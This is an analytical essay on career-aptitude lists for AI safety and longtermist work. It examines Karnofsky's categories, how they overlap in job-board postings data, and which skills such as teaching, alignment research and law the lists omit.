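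Omissions still matter, because people are less likely to explore something nobody has suggested to them. They matter more when one person draws most of the examples from organisations he knows, since he can easily overlook work that is rare there. Stating the filter in the post would have helped readers distinguish work that Karnofsky had forgotten from work that he thought people should come to later.

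The mixture of principles can also make failure hard to interpret. Someone who struggles to advance in academia might be a poor researcher, or a good one who chose a crowded field or had a bad supervisor. Someone who leaves government after two years may be politically skilled but dislike large institutions. When an entry is defined by an institution, a person who fails at it may be unsuited to the institution or unable to do the work, and they may need to try similar work elsewhere to find out which.

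The breadth of some categories is a more serious problem. A category is useful for exploration only if doing well at one part of it is evidence that a person would do well at the rest. Organisation building includes recruiting, events, accounting and corporate law, and there is little obvious reason to expect a good events manager to be a good accountant. Karnofsky recognised part of this problem by treating communications, finance and law as partial exceptions, but he kept them in the same category and offered no evidence that people who do well in one of the remaining specialities tend to do well in the others.

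Factor analysis could in principle test this, but it would need data on how well the same people perform at several kinds of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had ratings of occupations, which can show that jobs requiring one skill also tend to require another, but not that people who are good at one are good at the other. Until someone collects performance data for these aptitudes, a person who does badly in an operations job should conclude that they may be unsuited to operations, but be slow to give up on organisation building as a whole.

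## Where do the categories overlap?

Unlike the careers Karnofsky chose as examples, many jobs in AI safety fit three or four entries on his list at once.

### Four jobs that are hard to place

Think tanks study policy questions in the hope of influencing policymakers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, advertised for someone to lead a new team studying the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. According to CSET's *Frontier AI Research Lead*, this person would plan and carry out research, write for non-experts, brief policymakers, and help hire and manage less senior researchers.

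Karnofsky's research aptitude covers working out why experts disagree about what AI systems can do. Presenting the answer to officials is communication, and running the team is organisation building. The political and bureaucratic aptitude is also relevant, because think tanks are a common route into government. Early in the Obama administration, more than 60% of assistant secretaries at the US State Department came from think tanks. Academia arguably applies too, since CSET belongs to a university and requires a graduate degree, although Karnofsky had in mind a career that usually aims at a tenured professorship.

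Advisers classify think tank staff differently. Karnofsky counted them as communicators if their main goal was to make ideas compelling to policymakers. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* recommends CSET and other think tanks to people who want to do research. The effective altruism movement's website lists a part-time job at a foreign policy think tank in New York, *Research Fellow, Artificial Intelligence*, with the labels "Research", "Political & bureaucratic" and "Academia". These are close to Karnofsky's terms, but there is no label for communication, even though the fellow would turn research into recommendations and work with policymakers.

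Research managers are also hard to place. At MATS, each one supports several trainee researchers, known as scholars. Jeffrey Heninger, who does this job, describes it as somewhere between researcher and teacher. Some scholars want help with the technical details of their project, others need help planning their time, and others mainly need to talk about how stressful the programme is. Avery Griffin, a former research manager, had to find out in a 30-minute conversation how a scholar was really doing, including what the scholar was not saying. The job's people and project management belong under organisation building, its technical feedback draws on research ability, and the purpose of the whole programme is field-building.

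A security engineer at an AI lab fits the information security category, but may spend much of the week writing software. The engineer has to decide with other departments what needs protecting and get everyone to follow the rules, which is much like managing any other project. Some security engineers also study new kinds of attack, which most people would call research. This work would fall outside Karnofsky's research aptitude, which covers core longtermist questions, but within 80,000 Hours' broader research category.

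Professors of AI can fit even more categories, since most of what they do appears elsewhere on the list. Karnofsky used Berkeley's Stuart Russell as an example of academia. Sam Clarke, who had worked on AI governance for about three years, used Russell as an example of public communication in another list, *Aptitudes for AI governance work* (2023). Both choices are reasonable, and Russell has also helped build the field by training people like Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS who did a doctorate under him.

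### One task with two labels, or one job with two skills

These examples include two kinds of overlap. In one kind, a single task fits two categories. A security engineer who writes code to control who can open a file of model weights is doing both software engineering and information security, and a professor who publishes a paper on AI risk is doing both academic work and longtermist research.

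A research manager's job really requires two skills. Someone can criticize an experiment very well but fail to notice that the person running it is about to give up, while a sympathetic listener may have no idea whether the experiment makes sense. Imagining a person who is very good by one definition and poor by the other helps to tell which kind of overlap a job involves. If such a person is easy to imagine and would do the job badly, the job needs two skills.

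People using a list to assess themselves can follow the advice under either label if their work has two, but they shouldn't count it as two strengths. If they are considering a job that needs two skills, they have to ask whether they have both, because success in a job that used only one doesn't show that they have the other.

Overlap also affects how easily employers can fill a post. Suppose one candidate in ten could manage people well enough for a job and one in ten could follow the research. If these abilities were unrelated, only one in a hundred could do both. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* says research managers are scarce partly because they need strong interpersonal skills and management experience as well as some familiarity with AI safety research. Another reason is that the people who care most about AI safety generally want to do research themselves.

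It is less clear how good someone has to be at the second skill. Clarke thought that managers and mentors should be good at the work they supervise. 80,000 Hours says that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and recommends the job to project managers, people managers and executive coaches. MATS falls between the two. It considers enjoying work with people the main requirement, but also says that being friendly and supportive isn't enough without a technical background. Its research managers often have advanced degrees in technical subjects. These views are compatible if the job requires strong management skills and enough research ability to give useful feedback. In that case, the pool of candidates is much larger than if employers needed people who were outstanding at both.

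The pool may also be larger because aptitudes share some skills. Clarke listed several skills separately because they apply to many kinds of AI governance work. Everyone benefits from working quickly and from thinking about whether the work will have any effect. All the research aptitudes also require clear writing, sound judgement about evidence, and the ability to learn a new subject fast. Someone with these skills has a head start in several categories, so the abilities in the one-in-a-hundred example are unlikely to be completely unrelated. Clarke did not list leadership as a separate aptitude and described it as a combination of management and strategy.

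Finer categories would still overlap. Clarke divided work that Karnofsky would mostly have called research into four parts: broad strategic questions, developing policies, answering well-defined questions, and "distillation" (clarifying existing ideas and working out how best to present them). The division is useful to someone who is good at summarising a literature but struggles with questions that have no clear boundaries. But someone writing a single think tank report might do all four kinds of work, and so fit four of Clarke's categories rather than just Karnofsky's research category.

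### Hybrid aptitudes

Karnofsky covered jobs that need two skills under the heading "Hybrid aptitudes". He gave the example of someone who is reasonably strong, but not exceptional, at both software engineering and management. This person might contribute more by managing engineers than they could with either skill alone. He also noted that research and communication often go together in effective altruism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, developed arguments about the dangers of advanced AI and presented them in the book *Superintelligence*.

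Karnofsky thought people should ideally build a hybrid by starting with one aptitude and adding another once they notice it would complement the first and improve their options. He generally advised against pursuing several at once early in a career, because "specialization is powerful". He also believed it usually takes a long time to become good enough at anything to be in demand. Someone who divides their first few years between programming and management may end up without a strong reference for either.

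The research managers at MATS mostly followed the order he recommended. Filan earned a doctorate in AI, decided against a research career, and realised that talking to other people about their research had been one of the best parts of the doctorate. Heninger worked on nuclear fusion, taught physics to undergraduates and studied the history of technology. Griffin was a MATS scholar before managing others. None of them describes having planned to become a research manager. Their accounts come from a post MATS wrote to attract applicants, though, so it features people for whom the combination worked out.

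Filan also roughly estimates the value of the combination. Scholars say on average that research management helps them get 18% more done during the programme, so a manager with about six scholars adds roughly as much as one extra scholar would (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). Filan calls it plausible but not obvious that these numbers can be taken at face value. People are not very good at estimating how productive they would have been without help, and scholars may be generous when rating someone who has been kind to them.

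Evidence from the wider job market suggests that combining skills is valuable. The 80,000 Hours career guide cites the economist David Deming, who found that jobs involving social skills have grown more than average. Outside computing, jobs that require mathematics have become a smaller share of employment, and their wages have grown more slowly than average. Jobs that require both technical and social skills have grown fastest. 80,000 Hours suggests that people with both can help connect a technology to its uses in the world. It sees a huge need for people who understand AI or synthetic biology and are also skilled in policy or communication.

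Deming's finding supports having two skills at some point, but it doesn't show when to acquire the second. 80,000 Hours says this depends on the field. Employers judge salespeople mainly on sales, so a salesperson should concentrate on selling. It adds that one impressive achievement usually leads to more opportunities than several moderate ones. Many jobs in organisation building, by contrast, need a generalist who knows something about management, operations, marketing and communications, and understands what the organisation does. For example, a chief of staff needs "a mix of skills", according to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025).

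Karnofsky's advice therefore seems best suited to people who start in research, engineering or security. Combining two skills is valuable only if some job uses both, and people who already work in a field can more easily see which second skill their colleagues lack. A beginner who decides to combine, say, law and machine learning is making the kind of long-range forecast that Karnofsky distrusted. In organisation building, by contrast, people often pick up several skills together, especially at the small, growing organisations he recommended.

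Many jobs that require a combination of aptitudes are not open to beginners. CSET wanted its lead to have experience managing projects or teams, and even the less senior version of the post required at least three years of research and policy analysis.

### Which skills do employers ask for together?

The most detailed evidence on overlap comes from Weronika Zurek's analysis of 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours supplied the data, which included one or more skill tags for each posting. Zurek has a master's degree in applied psychology and spent the first half of 2026 on a field-building fellowship at Constellation.

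Research was the most common tag, at 43% of postings. Policy followed at 24.4%, software engineering at 20.7%, operations at 19.2%, information security at 18.7% and management at 14%. Outreach, the closest tag to Karnofsky's communicator aptitude, was on only 6.9%. Data, legal and finance were each on less than 3%, and 4.8% of postings were tagged "other". The newer strategy tag has been on 12.2% of postings since June 2024. There are no tags for founding organisations, community building or academia, so the study can't show how those categories overlap with the rest.

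The counts add up to 6,013 tags, or about 1.65 per posting. Zurek mentions postings with two or three tags but none with more. If three was the maximum, between about a third and two-thirds of postings had more than one tag.

Research and policy were the most common pair, appearing together on 414 postings. But a pair can be common simply because both of its tags are. Research was on 43% of all postings, so if the two tags were independent, it would have been on about 383 of the 890 policy postings. In general, the expected number is the product of the two tags' counts divided by 3,654, the total number of postings. The table applies this formula to seven of the eight most common pairs. The other, strategy and management, needs separate treatment because strategy did not have its own tag for the whole period.

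| Pair of tags | Observed | Expected if independent | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and policy | 414 | 383 | 1.08 |
| Research and software engineering | 362 | 326 | 1.11 |
| Software engineering and information security | 231 | 142 | 1.63 |
| Research and information security | 192 | 294 | 0.65 |
| Operations and management | 153 | 98 | 1.56 |
| Research and management | 148 | 220 | 0.67 |
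| Policy and management | 108 | 125 | 0.87 |

The most common pair is therefore not the most closely connected. Software engineering and information security appear together far more often than the formula predicts, as do operations and management. Zurek tells people with a background in policy, software or data that research skills are particularly important for them, because almost half of the postings with those tags (46.5% for policy and 47.8% for software) also had the research tag. These shares are only slightly above the 43% for all postings, so by this measure research skills matter about as much in policy and software as in other fields.

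The strongest associations Zurek reports involve rare tags. Of the 43 finance postings, 27 also had the operations tag, compared with about eight predicted by the formula. Of the 44 legal postings, 27 also had the policy tag, compared with a predicted 11. These counts are small, but the gaps are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why the baseline is rough

The formula assumes that each tag appears independently of the others. If that were true, about 15% of postings would have no tags, and some would have four or five. But every posting has at least one tag and, apparently, no more than three. Someone who has already chosen two tags for a posting can add only one more, which makes any given pair less likely than the formula predicts.

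Because of this effect, an average pair occurs only an estimated 56% to 84% as often as the formula predicts. If all the tags were independent, the postings would contain about 4,230 pairs in total. They actually contain between about 2,360 and 3,540, since there are 6,013 tags and each posting has one to three.

This changes how to read some of the table. Research and management appear together 67% as often as expected, which is within the range for an ordinary pair and so does not by itself suggest that employers avoid combining them. The same is true of research and information security. Research and policy, at 108%, are more closely connected than they first appear. The excess for software and security is even harder to attribute to chance.

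The operations figures also include some strategy jobs, because 80,000 Hours put those under the operations tag before mid-2024. Zurek used Claude to estimate that about 554 of the 702 operations postings were really operations jobs, but warned that the estimate was not very reliable. Since mid-2024, about 35% of strategy postings have also had the management tag. If the same was true of the roughly 148 mislabelled postings, about 101 postings really combined operations with management. That is more than the expected 78, but the connection is weaker than the table suggests.

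Strategy is closely connected to management. Management appears in 35% of strategy postings, about two and a half times its rate among all postings. That fits Clarke's description of leadership as a combination of the two.

Tags also don't show whether a job needs two skills or is a single task that fits two labels. Much of the work tagged both research and policy is probably research about policy, which is a single activity. Much security engineering is probably also a single activity with two tags. Research management does need two skills, and is one of the clearest examples of a hybrid job in AI safety. But a count of jobs tagged both research and management could easily miss it, because 80,000 Hours tells people who want such jobs to look under its operations and strategy tags.

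### Differences between employers

Zurek also sorted some of the postings by type of employer. The AI lab category had 645 postings from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Information security was the most common tag, at 48.7%, followed by software engineering at 39.2% and research at 37.1%. Anthropic had 253 of these postings, and its own percentages were similar.

Across all postings, the software and security tags appear together more often than the formula predicts. About half of this excess arises because both skills are more common at the labs than elsewhere. The rest comes almost entirely from other employers, where 102 postings had both tags and the formula predicts 62. Within the labs, 129 postings had both, close to the predicted 123. This suggests that other employers want one person to do both jobs more often than the labs do, perhaps because their teams are smaller.

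Security engineers at labs are easier to classify than the definitions suggest. About 41% of lab security postings also had the software tag and 17% had the research tag, so a large share had neither. A moderate programmer who wants to do security work at a lab need not assume that every such job is out of reach, although a job without the software tag may still involve programming.

Research and policy overlap more than expected at non-governmental organisations and less than expected in public institutions. At the 53 non-governmental organisations that Zurek identified, 76 of 440 postings had both tags, against an expected 61. In public institutions, 66 of 386 postings had both, against an expected 102. Think tanks and similar organisations seem to want people who can do both research and policy, while governments more often advertise for one or the other. This may not be true of governments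 in general, because 215 of the 386 postings came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which hires an unusual number of technical researchers. Software engineering was on a third of its postings but on only 11.7% of those from other public institutions.

Universities come closest to wanting a single skill. Of their 229 postings, 85.6% had the research tag, including 46 of the 51 tagged policy. The outreach tag was on 21% of postings at non-governmental organisations, three times the share for the whole job board. Zurek concluded that people with strong outreach backgrounds would probably find work at non-governmental organisations, but not at labs or in public institutions.

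### Leadership roles

Zurek identified 349 leadership postings by looking for titles with words like "Chief", "Head" or "Director", excluding assistants. Management appeared on 52.4% of them, operations on 35.5%, policy on 33.8% and strategy on 27.2%. Research appeared on only 8.6%, compared with 43% of all postings, and software engineering on 2.9%. The most common combination was management with operations, which appeared on about a fifth of the leadership postings. Almost half of all postings that combined those two skills were leadership roles. 80,000 Hours' career review *Scaling organisations making AI go well* also groups senior management and operations jobs together, and says that fast-growing organisations often struggle to fill them.

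Zurek concluded that turning researchers into leaders is probably not the way to meet the field's needs, but warned against reading too much into the low figure for research. The warning deserves more weight than the conclusion because the tags seem incomplete. Nearly half of these postings for chiefs, heads and directors lacked the management tag, though many of those jobs probably involve management. Many leadership roles may likewise require some research ability that the tags don't record.

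Zurek's way of selecting postings could also leave a job like the one at CSET out of the leadership figures. That job involves both setting a team's research strategy and managing its staff, but a title like "Frontier AI Research Lead" contains none of the words Zurek gives as examples.

### How far to trust the tags

A job board shows only the advertised jobs that its staff choose to include. Zurek expects leadership and senior jobs to be heavily under-represented because organisations often fill them privately. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) makes the same point about senior jobs in general. Jobs that need two well-developed skills are likely to be among these senior jobs, so the study may understate how much employers want hybrids.

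80,000 Hours saw demand for policy skills rise after mid-2023 and noted that this coincided with its decision to rank AI governance and policy as its top career path. Some of the increase could be due to 80,000 Hours searching harder for such jobs. It said that it might be better at finding good jobs at nonprofits, which it knows well, than at companies or in government. It also says on the job board that it may miss good openings at new organisations, very large ones, and those outside the US and UK.

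Zurek's comparison of the four employer types is also incomplete, covering only 1,700 of the 3,654 postings because many of the 540 organisations, especially small companies, were hard to classify. An employer may post the same job twice or fill several places through one advertisement, though Zurek doubted that this affected the results much.

The number of postings also doesn't measure how many people can do the work. Research is the most common tag, but Zurek later wrote that 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete technical research fellowships in 2026. An employer could find it much harder to find someone with a less common combination.

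Finally, the tags depend on judgements that are often quick. When 80,000 Hours knows the organisation and the type of role, its staff normally spend less than a minute on the details of a posting before deciding whether to include it. 80,000 Hours calls decisions about how to categorise jobs "difficult and complex" and says it is surely wrong about some of them.

Skill labels for the same programme can vary considerably on the effective altruism website's opportunities board. The listing for Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* with a September 2025 deadline has one label, "Research". The listing for the round with a May 2026 deadline has five: research, software engineering, understanding of AI governance, forecasting and entrepreneurship. The programme may have changed between rounds, but the earlier listing already offered to help fellows launch new initiatives and did not have the entrepreneurship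 label.

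## What work do the lists leave out?

Readers of Karnofsky's 2021 post soon proposed aptitudes he had missed, and other candidates have emerged as AI safety organisations have grown and found certain jobs hard to fill. Karnofsky favours work that people can try early and build a career on, which is a fair test for these candidates. By that test, four omissions look like mistakes: teaching, technical research on AI alignment, knowledge of an emerging power such as China and, less clearly, law. Most of the other candidates are later stages of careers he already covered, or new uses for an ability already on the list.

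### Three early proposals

One reader proposed an aptitude for negotiation and navigating conflicting interests. People with this aptitude know what they want from a dispute, can work out what others want even when the others cannot say it clearly, and think of settlements nobody had considered. The reader's tentative examples included American politicians who pass bipartisan bills, officials who work out the details of international agreements, and lawyers who handle mergers.

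The main argument for including it was a story about an AI company in 2050. The company has longtermist aims and has just made a breakthrough. With 10 to 100 times its current resources, it might be able to build an AI system that transforms the world. It now has to decide whether and how to tell its main investors, the American and Chinese governments and the big technology companies. People with the aptitudes on Karnofsky's list could have founded this company, run it well, written its software, kept spies out of its computers and won it some sympathy in government. But none of his entries is mainly about how to conduct these conversations or reach a good outcome when the parties want different things.

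The reader suspected that this ability was rare and undervalued in effective altruism. One possible reason was that people who think a lot about how ideal reasoners would come to agree can overlook conflicts of interest between actual people. The reader also thought, from anecdotal evidence, that some effective altruist organisations had been run less well because they lacked this ability.

Karnofsky was probably right to reply that people usually develop negotiation skills later in their careers. Few employers would let a new graduate negotiate a merger or a treaty. However, he listed entrepreneurship, which he also told most people to postpone, so late development alone doesn't explain why he left negotiation out. The story also seems less remote now that the US government has forced Anthropic to disable a newly released model. Advice to develop negotiation skills would best suit people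 who are already managers or officials. They could judge their progress by the signs the reader suggested, such as having helped settle several disputes to both sides' benefit, or getting along well with two groups that cannot have a good conversation with each other.

Another reader proposed adding education and training, but said it might just be an extension of community building. The reader divided it into knowing how to teach, knowing the subject, and organising a course so that practical problems do not disrupt learning. People would start by explaining things informally to friends, then lead discussions and teach workshops, and eventually run a course or lecture series for more than 50 people. Someone who got good feedback at that last stage was probably on track.

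Teaching passes Karnofsky's filter more easily than several of the aptitudes he listed. Students can try it as teaching assistants, and schools, universities and companies everywhere employ people who do it well. It also matters a good deal to AI safety, which now trains thousands of newcomers a year through courses and fellowships. Karnofsky says in his entry on academia that schoolteachers who introduce students to important ideas could have a lot of impact, but schoolteachers are not on an academic career track and would get little from the advice in that entry.

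Teaching is also different from community building. Someone can be excellent at getting people to come to an event and poor at explaining a technical argument to them. The proposed test does need work, because students may enjoy a course that teaches them very little. The reader later listed measuring whether students learn as a teaching skill, and the results would be a better sign of progress than student feedback.

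The third proposal concerned people who start companies to make money and give it away. Karnofsky had defined an entrepreneur as someone who builds an organisation to work on a longtermist goal. A reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy and much of the rest of effective altruism existed only because some people had become very wealthy and donated. Karnofsky replied that he had mentioned for-profit start-ups as a way to learn. He agreed that they could also be useful for making money, and edited the post to say so.

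Founding a company to fund others does not need a separate entry, since founders of software firms and charities alike have to hire people, find money and decide what to neglect. Broadening the existing entry, as Karnofsky did, seems enough. It is less clear how strongly advisers should encourage people to found companies for this purpose. In 2021 Karnofsky thought people had probably overemphasised earning to give. He also knew of no obvious place where longtermists could donate unlimited sums, as people concerned with global health could to GiveWell's top charities. AI safety has since found far more uses for money, but few people in the field can decide which of them to fund.

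### Technical research and law

The 2021 list has no entry for technical alignment research, so someone who wanted to do it would have had to look under both software engineering and academia. Neither entry's test quite fits alignment research, which makes it hard for them to judge their progress. An alignment researcher has to choose an informative experiment, get it to work on a real model and draw the right conclusion from it. A good engineer could earn excellent references for years without ever choosing an experiment.

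In 2021, few people could have tried this work early and relied on it for a career. The many fellowships in technical AI safety have changed that. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded an organisation. An independent tally of several programmes also came to around 80%, though Zurek, who studied the job-board tags, cautioned that the true share might be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

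Getting a place is much harder, because many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some receive thousands of applications each round, so their staff have little time to read each one and probably turn away many good candidates for fairly random reasons. "Reliably" therefore overstates the chance of a career in alignment research alone. But people who train for it learn machine learning skills that employers outside the field also want, and Karnofsky did not require that a career serve longtermist goals directly. On balance, technical alignment research now deserves its own entry, and Karnofsky included it in his 2023 list of jobs.

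Lawyers would have to look in three places to find their work in Karnofsky's list. He put corporate law under organisation building, mentioned law school as one route into government, and counted judges among the people with political and bureaucratic aptitudes. 80,000 Hours includes legal oversight among the skills for building organisations. Neither list has much guidance for a lawyer who wants to draft rules for AI developers or work out what existing law already requires of them. This kind of legal work may be needed more often, since most of the legal postings in Zurek's analysis were also tagged as policy.

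Karnofsky's advice to learn these skills at almost any organisation suits a company lawyer, but could lead a future policy lawyer to spend years on contracts. Trying law requires long training, but so does trying academia, and lawyers have more employers to choose from than would-be professors. The case for giving law its own entry is still weaker than the case for teaching or alignment research, because AI safety organisations advertise few legal jobs.

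### What the word "generalist" covers

Finance fits well enough where Karnofsky put it. People in the field sometimes distinguish "hard" operations, such as finance and legal work, from "soft" operations, such as managing programmes. AI safety organisations can typically hire for hard operations from outside the field, but for soft operations they usually want someone who already understands it. An accountant can therefore follow Karnofsky's advice, get good at the job anywhere and apply later, but a programme manager who does the same may still lack the understanding of the field that employers want.

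Employers seem to have the most trouble finding senior operations staff, such as heads of operations and chiefs of staff. An organisation that cannot fill one of these posts may be unable to grow, even if it can find researchers to hire. Anecdotally, most candidates have either the experience or a commitment to the mission, but not both.

In 2026, two people trying to move into AI safety from management jobs elsewhere investigated how organisations hire for operations, organisation building and research management. They approached about 20 organisations and based their findings on seven interviews and one written response. Two of the interviews were with the same person, so they heard from at most seven people. Most of these people worked in field-building or governance, and the two interviewers acknowledged that they had not yet spoken to enough people at technical organisations.

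Interviewees said a personal connection was the most reliable way into these jobs. Open hiring rounds often brought in few applicants, or people who knew too little about the field. Employers also found that written applications no longer showed who could think clearly, because anyone can now produce one with AI. One participant, who matches candidates with employers, said that about half of the roles they filled in a year were close to AI safety operations.

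Several interviewees thought there were plenty of motivated juniors but too few experienced people. They believed a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while a junior would need years to acquire the same judgement and contacts. One organisation reported that hiring a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions had made it much more effective.

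The head of a small, established research organisation saw no shortage of operations staff and did not count hiring them among the organisation's main challenges. A referral had solved its most recent difficulty. The interviewers suggested that referrals may hide a wider shortage from employers with good networks. They may be right, but this makes the claim of a shortage hard to test, because even an employer who fills every post can count as evidence for it. With so few interviews, the safest reading is that some organisations struggle to find operations staff and others do not.

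One commenter on the study, who runs a career bootcamp, was surprised to hear that senior people were scarce. The bootcamp had attracted relatively large numbers of accomplished professionals who wanted to change fields, many of them interested in AI safety. If the commenter is right, part of the difficulty may be that employers do not meet these people or cannot interpret their CVs. The interviewers had similarly noticed that managers who have spent most of their careers in AI safety or effective altruism may not know how to judge experience in consulting, government or industry.

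Another commenter, who had run a small AI safety organisation, was "pretty skeptical" that anyone could learn enough in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring. An accountant might be happy to remain one, but an employer would have to limit how far someone with little grasp of strategy could rise, and another organisation might later hire that person for an unsuitable job. This objection applies mainly to people who will have to make strategic decisions, and much less to accountants.

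A third commenter objected to the label "generalist", saying that people apply it to every non-technical role although each is "a specialization in its own right". The interviewers replied that they had meant the word as shorthand and had said so. The objection still applies to lists of aptitudes, since Karnofsky's organisation-building entry is too broad in the same way.

None of this calls for a new entry for senior operations, because people reach such posts by succeeding at the work Karnofsky already described under organisation building. But his advice is mostly about how to begin, so it offers less to someone who has run operations elsewhere for 15 years and wants to move. One of the interviewers looked for fellowships that would help with such a move and found only about six.

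### Grantmaking, research management and leadership

Karnofsky treated grantmaking as a form of research. Julian Hazell, who leads AI strategy at the Astralis Foundation and used to make grants at Coefficient Giving, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do it for AI safety. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even if 60 people distributed $200 million, each would be responsible for an average of over $3 million. Jake Mendel, who works on technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, has said that when people wonder why the team isn't doing something, there is a good chance that it lacks the capacity to think about it. The work could grow quickly if Anthropic goes public and the people who own its shares start to donate.

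Advisers have mostly presented grantmaking as something to do later in a career. 80,000 Hours has suggested first becoming an excellent generalist in one field. For example, someone might do technical AI safety work, rise into management at an AI lab and then perhaps move to a funder. Probably Good, another career advice organisation, describes grantmaking as an opportunity that branches out of other careers. This view makes sense because a grantmaker needs to know a field broadly, know many of the people in it and spot the flaws in a proposal quickly, and most people take years to learn this.

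Some grantmakers have had much shorter careers. Hazell's job at Coefficient Giving was his first full-time position in AI safety after graduate school. Mendel thinks even junior grantmakers can help develop the technical team's strategy, because it is still underdeveloped.

Juniors who get these jobs do not necessarily do them well, and some people have complained that the grantmakers who fund AI policy have little direct experience of advocacy. One grantmaker in this area, who also started young, defended the practice by arguing that senior people in AI safety usually have other work that is at least as valuable. The grantmaker added that experienced candidates from outside do not always turn out to be good choices, so it is usually better to hire someone young who shares the funder's values and give them time to learn. The grantmaker also considered advocacy experience less useful than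 it sounds, because advocates get little evidence about whether their actions changed a policy or whether the policy reduced any risk, and they often disagree strongly about what helped.

The first two arguments explain why funders hire inexperienced people, but do not show that experience has little value. The third may imply too much. If advocates learn little from results they see up close, a grantmaker who sees them from further away will presumably learn even less, and giving a young recruit time to learn will not help much. Experience should also teach some things that do not depend on knowing the final result, such as whether a small group could get a meeting with the officials it proposes to brief. The problem is less severe in technical grantmaking, because a grantmaker can read the papers a project produces.

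Long experience therefore seems useful for grantmaking but is clearly not required to get a job. Grantmaking still fits Karnofsky's filter poorly, because a profession of 30 to 60 people cannot offer many openings, even though funders are expanding fast. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in size. It makes more sense to leave grantmaking under research, where a beginner can practise judging claims and use that skill in many other jobs if no funder hires them.

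Research management similarly depends on abilities that people build elsewhere. One participant in the 2026 interviews thought a strong project manager would struggle without some research background, while another thought seniority mattered more and a newcomer could pick up the context in weeks. On either view, a beginner would start with research or management, and Karnofsky's heading for hybrids already covers people who later combine the two.

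It is hard to tell whether AI safety is short of leaders. Leadership and strategy came first in a 2024 survey about which skills effective altruism would most need to recruit, but the answer for AI safety alone could be different. Zurek suspects a shortage, partly because leaders, like the founders Kidd wrote about, often get no more pay or status than researchers. Nobody has published systematic data, and vacancies can be misleading, because when an organisation fails to find a new leader, a researcher may take over out of duty and leave no vacancy for outsiders to see. Karnofsky put executive leadership under organisation building, and it does not need its own entry, since hardly anyone can start there.

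### Knowledge of a place or a subject

Two of the skill sets on the 80,000 Hours list have no real counterpart on Karnofsky's. One is knowledge of an emerging power, especially China. This fits Karnofsky's definition of an aptitude quite well, because someone working at a bank, a newspaper or a foreign ministry can learn the country's language and how its institutions work, and later apply that knowledge to AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons. He may have left it out because he regarded it as knowledge of a subject rather than an ability.

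Expertise on China also passes his filter. Students can take a language course or spend a term abroad to find out whether the subject suits them, and many employers outside longtermism want people who know China. People who work on AI governance value knowledge of the Chinese AI industry. Opportunities vary from person to person, because some government jobs require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, and many governance jobs are tied to Washington or Brussels.

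The other skill set, specialist knowledge of an important subject, would make a poor entry on Karnofsky's list because it has no common content. A vaccine researcher and a chip designer need to practise different things and could not use the same test to judge whether they were on track. The academia entry already covers some of these people, since Karnofsky named biology, climate science and economics among the promising fields.

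Anthropology is an example of the difficulty. During an Ebola crisis, anthropologists were vital because they understood how burial practices might spread the disease and how to change them. 80,000 Hours concludes that at least a few people with this expertise are needed in work on biological risks, although it would not often recommend the field. A student who studied anthropology hoping to be useful in an epidemic would have been making a strange bet. The advice to look for such gaps is much more useful to people who already have a speciality.

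### How readers shape the lists

The lists omit some useful skills partly because few of an adviser's readers have them, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges about its own list. This is a sensible use of limited space, since most readers gain little from advice about work they will never do. But a reader whose skill is missing cannot tell whether the editors thought it unhelpful or knew few people who had it.

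The habit may also reinforce itself. A trade union negotiator who finds nothing about negotiation on the list has little reason to come back. Negotiators then remain rare among readers, so the editors have no more reason to include the skill next time.

Advisers can easily miss what a field lacks when their readers resemble the people already in it. The 2026 interviewees described AI safety as a young and rather uniform field. One said that colleagues there were much younger on average than in any other sector they had worked in. Several saw an increasingly urgent need for people who understand how businesses and governments work and can talk credibly to people who don't share the field's vocabulary. Experienced outsiders are probably also uncommon among the readers of a page that opens with advice for people early in their careers.

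Advisers can do better than this, as Karnofsky did when he listed information security despite knowing hardly any effective altruists who were far along in it. Their shortage among his readers was a good reason to tell those readers about the work.

Karnofsky's decision to address longtermists may have put off some people who could have used the list. The reader who raised for-profit founding was enthusiastic about effective altruism but ambivalent about longtermism, and found the framing somewhat unwelcoming. This reader thought the first five aptitudes were just as relevant to people who want to do good in other ways, and compared the post to advice addressed to women when only a few parts of it depended on gender. Karnofsky said he regretted this and added a link to his explanation. An experienced manager with no view about the far future could still reasonably have assumed the post was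 not for them.

80,000 Hours does tell people whose best skill is missing from its list to consider using that skill, and says that almost anything a person can excel at is worth keeping on their shortlist. It cites Arnold Schwarzenegger, who went from bodybuilding to films to governor of California, though few people can plan on a career like his. It also cites Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model who talked to experts about climate change, became convinced that nuclear energy was unfairly unpopular, and created a social media character to promote it. 80,000 Hours recommends that people with unusual skills also start by asking experts on a problem where the gaps are.

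## Can an aptitude list tell someone what to do?

Karnofsky expected some readers to ask which of the nine aptitudes does the most good, but he declined to rank them. He thought impact probably varied much more between people with the same aptitude than between aptitudes. In his view, someone with a one-of-a-kind talent for any of the nine would have an enormous expected impact, and someone merely successful would still have a very high one. Someone barely keeping their job would have less than either, even if the job looked important. He did believe that some aptitudes do more good than others at a given level of success, but he called his guesses about which ones "pretty wild" and said they would depend on his current views about causes and on a world that could change quickly.

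He offered two rules of thumb instead. The first was to do what you will succeed at, which he put as "minimise N", where N is the number of people who are more in demand for an aptitude than you are. The second was to take seriously your feelings about what to try next. He thought people learn faster when they follow their curiosity, though he did not think such feelings usually point to the right final job.

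N is a rank, so its meaning depends on how many jobs there are. A person who ranks 40th in a line of work with ten jobs is worse placed than one who ranks 400th in a line of work with a thousand. Anyone can also make N small by choosing something obscure enough, so the rule only makes sense for choosing among useful aptitudes. Beginners cannot observe N, and at best they can ask colleagues whether anyone better comes to mind.

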